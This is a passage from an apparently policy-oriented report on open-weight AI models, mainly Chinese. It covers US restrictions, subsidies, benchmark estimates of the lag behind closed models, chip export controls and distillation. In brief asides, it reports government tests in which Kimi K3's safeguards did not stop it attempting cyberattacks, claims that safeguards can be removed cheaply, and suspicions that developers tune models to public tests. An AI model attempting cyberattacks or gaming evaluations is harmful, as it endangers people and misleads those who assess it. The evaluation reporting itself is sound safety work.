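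Kotasthane and colleagues expected restrictions to begin around late 2028. By then, they thought, China would have only a few large developers for officials to coordinate, foreign customers would find it hard to leave Chinese clouds, and further free releases would do little more damage to American companies. They compared AI to solar panels, which China never stopped exporting because its manufacturers benefited from selling them everywhere. The October draft arrived two years ahead of that forecast. It also covers some solar-panel manufacturing technology, though not the panels themselves. It treats AI similarly, since foreigners could buy a model's answers more freely than its weights.

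### American restrictions

US restrictions have so far applied mainly to the government's own computers. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). NASA and some other agencies had already issued their own bans.

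The No Adversarial AI Act would extend this to a list of AI systems from countries the US treats as adversaries. Members of both parties introduced it in June 2025, and it would allow some exceptions and give companies a way to get off the list, according to FedScoop's *Congress seeks ban on government use of foreign adversary AI*. Congress had not passed it by 19 October 2026. A newer bill, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Its sponsors introduced it on 1 October, and the House sent it to a committee, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

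Two Republican committee chairmen want to go further by banning Chinese models from work on federal contracts and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They made these recommendations in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of the models.

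A ban on all private use would be much harder. Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC that it could violate the First Amendment's protection of speech, because anyone can download the models freely. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said the administration might also worry about harming startups that depend on the models. Both thought the government could more easily discourage its suppliers from using Chinese AI. That could affect a lot of private use, since a software company may not want to maintain separate products for the government and everyone else.

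Moonshot's new licence charges hosts, which may make US restrictions easier to defend in court. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that downloading published weights might count as receiving information, which some US trade laws exempt. But a host that signs a contract with Moonshot is plainly doing business with a Chinese company. Interconnected explains that the Commerce Department could try to block such deals on national security grounds, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list. For a future model above China's thresholds, the same contract could count as an export that Beijing has to approve.

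### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

The House committees compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American phone companies kept buying Huawei equipment after Congress warned that it was a security threat, because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees fear that Chinese developers, many of which lose money, will use state support to keep prices low until customers depend on them, and then charge more. They see the new licences as a sign that this has begun.

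Chinese developers do get substantial government help. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that three Chinese regions offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. Kotasthane and colleagues report that provincial governments also offer vouchers covering 20–50% of the cost of the computing used to train models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), concludes that government support has played a substantial role in the success of open-weight models, but that there is no guarantee it will continue.

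Subsidies can't explain all of the low prices. An American host that runs DeepSeek's weights pays for its own chips and electricity, so its price reflects what the model costs to run in America. The subsidies matter more for the next model, which a developer might delay or keep closed if it had to pay the full cost of training.

Supporters of open weights reply that a downloaded model is much safer to depend on than a phone network, because nobody can take it back or cut off the customer, the way Anthropic cut off Windsurf. If Moonshot stopped publishing models, Anysphere, which makes Cursor, could keep using the coding model it built from Kimi K2.5. But Anysphere would eventually need a new base model to keep up with competitors, so it would still depend on somebody's future releases.

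Running a model at home can also keep a customer's data away from China, but it doesn't remove what the developer trained into the weights. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes DeepSeek refusing to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and repeating official positions on Taiwan. Some of this filtering may happen in the app, but Webster says that developers build some political discipline into the weights too. This would matter a great deal in a news or education product, but very little in one that processes invoices. Customers can train a model further to change its behaviour.

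The committees also warn that Chinese models may have security flaws that ordinary tests miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds this part of their report vague because any AI system could have such flaws. The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files for tampering and treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which are sensible precautions with American models too. So far, the public evidence supports careful testing more than it supports the claim that American businesses are already running sabotaged models.

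The evidence that criminals and spies could misuse open models is stronger. In August, Webster cited a joint US and British government analysis that found leading Chinese models well behind the best American ones at cyberattacks, although K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. A month later, according to the committees, an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US government's standards institute also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The committees say someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

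An American company would not reduce this danger by giving up the model, because attackers can download it anyway. Zhipu cannot recall the weights if they turn out to be more dangerous than it thought. But the danger gives governments a strong reason to stop the next release, which makes the supply less dependable even for customers who use the models safely.

### Open models from outside China

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, customers would still have other open models. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Google publishes Gemma, Nvidia publishes Nemotron, and the French company Mistral publishes many of its models. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, publishes Inkling.

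These models don't yet look like full replacements. In August 2026, Kotasthane and colleagues wrote that open models from Google, Nvidia and Meta trailed the Chinese ones in tests of coding, agent work and general intelligence. After interviewing American companies that use Chinese models, the House committees concluded that the US had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. Part of the difference is size, since the larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters, roughly one twenty-fourth as many as Kimi K3. That makes it far cheaper to run, and it may be good enough for simple work, but it is a poor substitute for K3 on the hardest tasks.

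The developers also have different incentives to release open models. OpenAI and Google earn money from closed models, so they have little reason to release the weights of anything close to their best. Nvidia has more reason to keep releasing open models, because it sells chips to anyone who runs a model, whoever trained it. But OpenAI and other closed developers also use enormous numbers of its chips, so Nvidia may not want to weaken them too much.

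Uren thinks the committees' best idea is for the US to build up its own open models, because American companies will otherwise keep turning to China. Kotasthane and colleagues also expect developers elsewhere to fill the gap if China restricts its models, now that Chinese companies have shown it can be done. They argue that China would mostly lose customers if this took only a few months, but would have real bargaining power if it took 12 to 18 months, especially over developing countries that had built on its models.

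In the bug-fixing example, closed-model prices would rise after Chinese releases stopped, until the best non-Chinese open model was better than the ageing Chinese ones. The highest closed-model price would level off at $5 if that model stayed eight months behind the frontier, and at $7 if it stayed a year behind.

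## How far behind open-weight models are

How much a closed developer can charge depends heavily on the lag between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Published estimates of this lag for the best open models of 2026 range from about two to ten months, and estimates for a single model can differ by six months.

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers have to choose which tests to use, what counts as catching up, and which date to start counting from. Any of these choices can change the answer by months.

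### Four months or six

Researchers can rarely use a single test to compare models released several years apart, because tests that were hard for GPT-4 are too easy for today's models, and many older models were never run on the newer tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lets researchers compare models that were run on different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

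In May 2026 Epoch AI used the index to estimate the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, its researchers did the following:

1. They found the open-weight model with the highest score among those already released.
2. They looked back at which model had held the top score on each earlier date.
3. They found the most recent date on which that leader was not significantly better than the open model.
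4. They counted the days since then.

The word "significantly" matters a lot here because ECI scores are uncertain. To account for this, the researchers randomly resampled their benchmark results many times, leaving some out and counting others more than once, and refitted the index each time. They treated an open model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these refits, so a model that scored lower in 94% of them would still count.

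By this rule, the average lag was four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. The best open model scored on average 8 points below the best model of any kind on the same day (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The 8-point gap fits the six-month figure better than the four-month one, because it represents nearly seven months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. The four-month average uses a more lenient standard. It measures the time since the best closed model was close enough to the open-weight model that their test scores couldn't reliably distinguish them.

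### Kimi K2.6 as an example

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The table shows how its lag on that day depends on which former leader it had caught up with.

| Former leader | ECI score | Last day in the lead | K2.6's lag if it had caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.2 | 17 November 2025 | 5.1 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 10 December 2025 | 4.3 months |
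| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 4 February 2026 | 2.5 months |

K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 Pro but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag under the strict rule was about five months. Under the lenient rule, it might also have caught up with Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 Pro, which were only 2 or 3 points ahead. This can't be determined from the scores alone, because the rule depends on how often K2.6 beat each model when the researchers refitted the index. But a difference of less than 3 points, well within the uncertainty of the scores, could halve the lag.

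The lag also depends on the starting date. If K2.6 matched GPT-5 Pro, the lag is 6.4 months counting from GPT-5 Pro's release on 7 October, but more than a month shorter counting from the day a better model replaced GPT-5 Pro.

K2.6 was 6.1 points behind the best model that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, which had scored 157.7. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap grew to almost 8 points, although K2.6's lag in time had grown by only three days.

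Comparisons made on a single day can therefore mislead, because they depend on who released a model last. Kimi K2.5, the previous version, was 6 points behind the best closed model when Moonshot released it on 27 January. By 5 March, after several releases of closed models, it was 9.5 points behind. Averaging over many days smooths this out, which is a good reason to prefer Epoch AI's average to a launch-day comparison.

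### Tests that developers can see

A model can look much closer to the frontier on tests its developer chose than in an outside evaluation. DeepSeek's own results suggested that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

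CAISI's method resembles the way examiners compare students who have sat different papers. It gives each model a capability score and each task a difficulty score, then chooses the scores that best explain which models solved which tasks:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

CAISI then rescales capability so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

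The US government has a stake in how American models compare with Chinese ones, and outsiders can't inspect some of CAISI's tests. But the agency committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. The tests cover hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, all weighted equally.

The choice of starting date may explain part of CAISI's longer estimate. GPT-5 came out eight and a half months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. But on the ECI, no closed model clearly beat GPT-5 until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A model that matched GPT-5 in April 2026 was about five months behind if we count from Gemini 3 Pro's release.

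Starting dates can't explain why DeepSeek's model did so much worse on some tests than on others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June.

| Test | Can developers see it? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 91% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
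| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75% | 74% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 42% | 44% | 61% | 78% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but 36 points behind on PortBench, an unpublished benchmark that CAISI built. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

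A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found a similar split, with the best open models four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. For each test, the researchers set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open one reached each threshold. This gave them about 110 delays.

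A likely reason is that developers train for public tests, as Cloutier and colleagues suspected in K3's case. Test questions can also leak into the training data. Both can happen with closed models too, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may tune for public tests more aggressively, and says this could make its estimate of the lag too short.

Private tests may measure different skills from public ones. Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but 17 points lower on PortBench, and both are closed American models. So a low PortBench score doesn't prove that a developer trained for the public test.

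Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one of them, and companies can see the questions in others when testers submit them through the companies' APIs. This could inflate closed models' scores and exaggerate the lag.

A badly configured host can also lower an open model's score. This matters most for private tests, because testers often avoid the developer's own API to keep the questions secret. CAISI largely ruled this out by running the downloaded weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on two public tests.

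For a business deciding whether to switch, the private results are probably the better guide, because no developer has had a chance to tune a model on the company's own code and documents, which makes them effectively a private test. Public results may still be a good enough guide for routine work. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 scored almost the same on science questions, and all the models in CAISI's comparison scored above 94% on its mathematics tests, so a customer with similar problems might not notice any lag.

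### Longer tasks and longer lags

The lag also depends on the kind of work. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures the lag in hacking with two sets of tests. The first set has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. On these, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

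The other kind of test is a simulated attack on a company's network. One network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

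These results fit the earlier point that small differences in reliability add up over a long task. But AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

The estimates for GLM-5.2 show how much results can vary for one model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) bases its estimate on a different combined score from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Another estimate comes from the SemiAnalysis study by Cloutier and colleagues, which tested models on long tasks in coding, research and office work.

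| Source | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Claude Opus 4.7, or slightly better | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

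The two independent studies that covered a broad range of demanding work both estimated that open-weight models are six months behind. The shortest estimate came from the company selling the model. yaroslavvb's estimate is harder to dismiss, but Artificial Analysis relies largely on well-known tests, which developers have had ample opportunity to tune their models for.

### Estimates since Kimi K3

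Kimi K3 may have been much closer to the frontier than GLM-5.2, at least on some tests. It beat Fable 5 on the tests run by Cloutier and colleagues, which would mean that open models caught up about seven weeks after Fable came out in early June. But the researchers themselves preferred Fable, which is a good reason not to take the result literally.

K3 did much worse in government tests of its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable closed models turned about 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code on the victim's computer, while K3 did so with none.

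K3 did better on the 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes didn't convert these results into a lag in months. They ran only a few tests because K3 was difficult to host, so the results are weak evidence of its ability in other areas.

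Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's research on the subject, includes more recent estimates. In October 2026, its researchers estimated that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier at hacking. In September, they reported a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used 60 photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Both estimates cover narrow skills, so neither replaces the broader estimate from May.

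These estimates also came before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Those releases could have immediately put open models further behind the best closed model, but they don't change how long open models took to reach earlier levels of capability.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All of these estimates can miss closed models that developers have finished but not released. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public test results to calculate an ECI score, and it warns that this may understate the lag. The requirement can also exclude open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had no ECI score. Its absence probably made little difference, since CAISI's results suggest that it was no better than Kimi K2.6.

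Counting restricted models can make open-weight models look further behind. On CAISI's Chrome hacking test, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Leaving out Mythos Preview would reduce the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed model from 36 percentage points to 19. On another hacking test, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview, so leaving out Mythos Preview would not change the gap.

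Even a closed model that is released may have existed for months beforehand. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5, if training ended in mid-February.

Suppose an open model matches Fable six months after Fable's release, and its developer spent one month preparing it for release. Measured from the end of one training run to the end of the other, the lag would be nearly nine months:

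6 months + 3.7 months of waiting for Fable − 1 month of waiting for the open model = 8.7 months

The time between releases is the right measure of the lag for the argument that open models limit prices, because a model customers can't buy yet doesn't affect how much they would pay for a released one today. The time between training runs is more relevant to the argument that leaders can use their best models to speed up their own research, since a developer can start doing that long before it sells the model.

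### Time to catch up and distance from the frontier

A six-month lag means that today's best open model is about as capable as the best closed model of six months ago. It doesn't mean that open models will match today's best closed model in another six months, as people often assume, because open developers may have caught up with an easy improvement and still be unable to reproduce a harder one.

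AISI makes this point about its own results. GLM-5.2 had matched the hacking ability of closed models from February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen. The four-month lag measured in June couldn't show whether open developers would match those jumps four months later, in August. K3's failure on the hardest part of the Chrome test suggests that they hadn't matched them by July.

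The difference in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. A six-month lag equals 7 ECI points at the recent pace, but it would equal 14 if closed developers doubled their pace and open ones stayed six months behind. Buyers care about the difference in what the models can do, so closed developers might then be able to charge more.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking, as well as about its size. Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that it is shrinking. They divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measured how long open developers took to match the first leading closed model of each. They concluded that the time halves with every era. It was 8.5 months in the reasoning era, from OpenAI's o1-preview to an updated version of DeepSeek R1, and 4.8 months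 in the agent era, from Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the halving depends on which model marks the start of the agent era. The researchers chose Opus 4.5 because people found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests. Open developers took six months to match GPT-5.2, so if the era starts with that model, the lag fell by less than a third. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the frontier, which has usually advanced by then.

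Two other studies reach opposite conclusions about whether open models are catching up, partly because they start their comparisons a month apart. yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months for the leading open models of 2026. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

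An Epoch AI study published in October 2025 found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months and 7 points since January 2023. A later Epoch AI study found averages of four months and 8 points. This small increase may not mean the gap is widening, because the later study covered only five months, compared with nearly three years for the first, and a single strong release could move the average a lot over such a short period.

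The scale also changed between the two studies. The original Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in the first study's data and 140.6 in the second's, while GPT-5 stayed at 150. K2's distance from GPT-5 therefore shrank from about 15 points to 9, although the model hadn't changed. A one-point difference between the two averages is far too small to show that the gap is widening.

The evidence that the gap is narrowing is strongest for hacking. Using the same 70 short tasks to compare models over time, AISI estimated that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind, and that the leading open models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind. The later estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 used different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap is widening again, but it makes further narrowing doubtful.

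The gap in general capabilities has shown no clear trend since early 2025. The most careful estimates for 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months, and tests that developers can't practise on suggest a gap in the upper half of that range or longer. In the bug-fixing example, widening the gap from four months to eight raises the highest price a seller could charge for a closed model from $3 to $5, still less than a third of what the seller could charge if there were no open model.

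## What keeps the followers close

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by more than 14, according to Epoch AI. Four things could explain why the lag isn't several years, even though Chinese developers have far less money and far fewer chips than the American leaders. They can reuse published methods, get more out of each chip, use chips abroad that they can't buy at home, and train their models on the leaders' outputs. How long the lag can stay this short depends on which of these matters most. Nobody can withdraw a method that other researchers already understand, but a government can cut off access to rented chips, and a closed developer can restrict who uses its models.

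### Published methods

Developers save a lot of work just by learning that an idea works. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI kept the training method private, but several other laboratories had reasoning models within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete with them. DeepSeek released one of these models, R1, in January 2025. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. DeepSeek then published its method and weights, so later followers had even less to work out.

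Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite having little public information to work from.

Copying still takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model, which might take three months, and would usually have to run experiments first to find out which details matter. The leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy a finished method. The spread of ideas helps explain why the lag isn't years, but the time needed for experiments and training suggests that followers will find it hard to get the lag much below three or four months.

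The leaders can also copy the followers by reading DeepSeek's papers, running its models and hiring its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for living costs. Many of the largest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI therefore doubts that shared ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

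### Getting more from each chip

Many leading open-weight models save computing power with a design called a mixture of experts. The network contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them to process each token. Taboga notes that R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. If a model of R1's size trains on 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

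6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

If all 671 billion parameters processed every token, training would take about 6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Using only some parameters for each token takes less compute, but probably makes the model less capable. A host also has to keep every expert in memory, including those a particular token doesn't need, which is one reason Kimi K3 is so hard to serve.

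DeepSeek has contributed other ways to save memory and computation. Its multi-head latent attention compresses the record that a model keeps of earlier text, so it needs less memory. Its group relative policy optimisation reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning. The model tries the same problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average, so the developer doesn't have to train a second model to estimate how well each attempt should score.

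Epoch AI thinks a shortage of chips may encourage this kind of invention, since a risky idea wastes less if it fails in a small training run. But a shortage makes it harder to test ideas at a large scale, and some methods save more as models get larger. The leaders can also adopt all of DeepSeek's methods.

Epoch AI has estimated the total number of calculations used to train some of these models (their training compute). The table compares these estimates with the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

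| Model | Released | Training compute (× 10²⁴ calculations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150.0 |
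| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the compute, and that gap is well within the uncertainty of the scores.

Ordinary progress explains only a small part of this. If better methods make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective every year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, they would have reduced the compute needed to match GPT-5 by a factor of about 1.6 by the time K2.5 came out, leaving a factor of seven unexplained. Better engineering at Moonshot and distillation could each account for some of that. The remaining factor may also be overstated, because the GPT-5 estimate is speculative and open-weight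 developers may tune their models more heavily for public tests.

Chinese engineers seem at least as good as American ones at building models of this size. Qwen3-235B, released within two weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 5 points higher with almost the same training compute. But OpenAI designed its model to be cheap to run, and the scores are uncertain enough that the real difference could be much smaller. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert says Chinese laboratories are probably slightly more efficient because they have to be, but that talk of a large advantage is misleading.

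### Computing power

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. That sounds like an enormous handicap, but the leaders' effective computing power grows so quickly that a tenfold difference amounts to less than a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth at 14-fold a year, counting both bigger budgets and better methods. If a follower has the same methods and its computing power grows at the same pace, its lag is:

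lag in years = log(leader's advantage) ÷ log(14)

| Leader's advantage in effective computing power | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months |
| 10 times | 10 months |
| 30 times | 15 months |

This is only a rough guide, but it shows why a company can be very short of chips and still be only months behind. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the ratio of the leaders' computing power to the followers' hasn't changed much so far, which is why the capability gap hasn't either.

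Recent figures for training compute are scarce. Epoch AI's table has none for GLM-5, GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6, or for the American models that followed GPT-5. Taboga gives Kimi K3's size but not its training compute. ChinaTalk reported that the most heavily trained Chinese models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations by October 2026. That is more than three times the estimate for Kimi K2.5 but less than a third of the estimate for GPT-5, which was by then more than a year old.

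#### Chips in China and abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It relaxed the policy for some chips in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to customers in the United States.

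Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. A 2023 rule barred exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country for an entity headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly mention renting out time on them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, as Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported.

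Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a forecast from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China. The claim doesn't establish where the chips were.

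The rules on renting computing power became much stricter on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres that share work count as one. The rule can also cover chips that a foreign data centre already owns, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

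The limit is low for a company that trains large models. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 750 chips would need about seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5 and more than two years to reach 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Using lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve those times. A developer could presumably still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, which would help with experiments but not with one large training run.

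China's own chipmakers can't yet make up the shortfall. Semafor reported that Chinese authorities were pushing AI companies to use domestic chips, but that Nvidia was still far ahead. Epoch AI thought in April that Chinese developers were unlikely to close much of the gap within two or three years, partly because domestic chip production would be hard to expand. Smuggling or a change in American policy could weaken the effect of the controls. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump suggested in November that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

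The new rule can't have affected any of the lags researchers have measured so far. If it raised the leaders' advantage from 10 times to 30, the lag would eventually grow by five months under the rough formula.

### Distillation and the accusations

Distillation, here meaning training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most disputed of the four causes. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues used the word more narrowly in a 2015 paper, in which they trained a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigned to each possible answer. Lambert points out that a rival's API doesn't provide enough of this information. A developer instead collects prompts and the rival model's text answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce similar answers.

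Distillation helps a company with few chips because it can pay for a hard answer once and train on it many times. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a typical project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies.

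The best-known accusation came from a competitor, Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The totals in the last column rest on Lambert's assumption that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Implied tokens |
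|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |

Anthropic said the companies mostly wanted Claude's skills in coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

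Lambert thinks the data could have noticeably improved MiniMax's and Moonshot's models, but that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used about 20 billion tokens for a similar stage of training. Token counts are a crude guide, though. Epoch AI says a developer can distil R1 with only about 4 billion tokens, the top of the range for DeepSeek.

Anthropic competes with all three companies, and it used the accusation to argue for tighter controls on chips. It reported high confidence in its findings but based them largely on account records that outsiders can't check. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training K3 on such data, according to Taboga.

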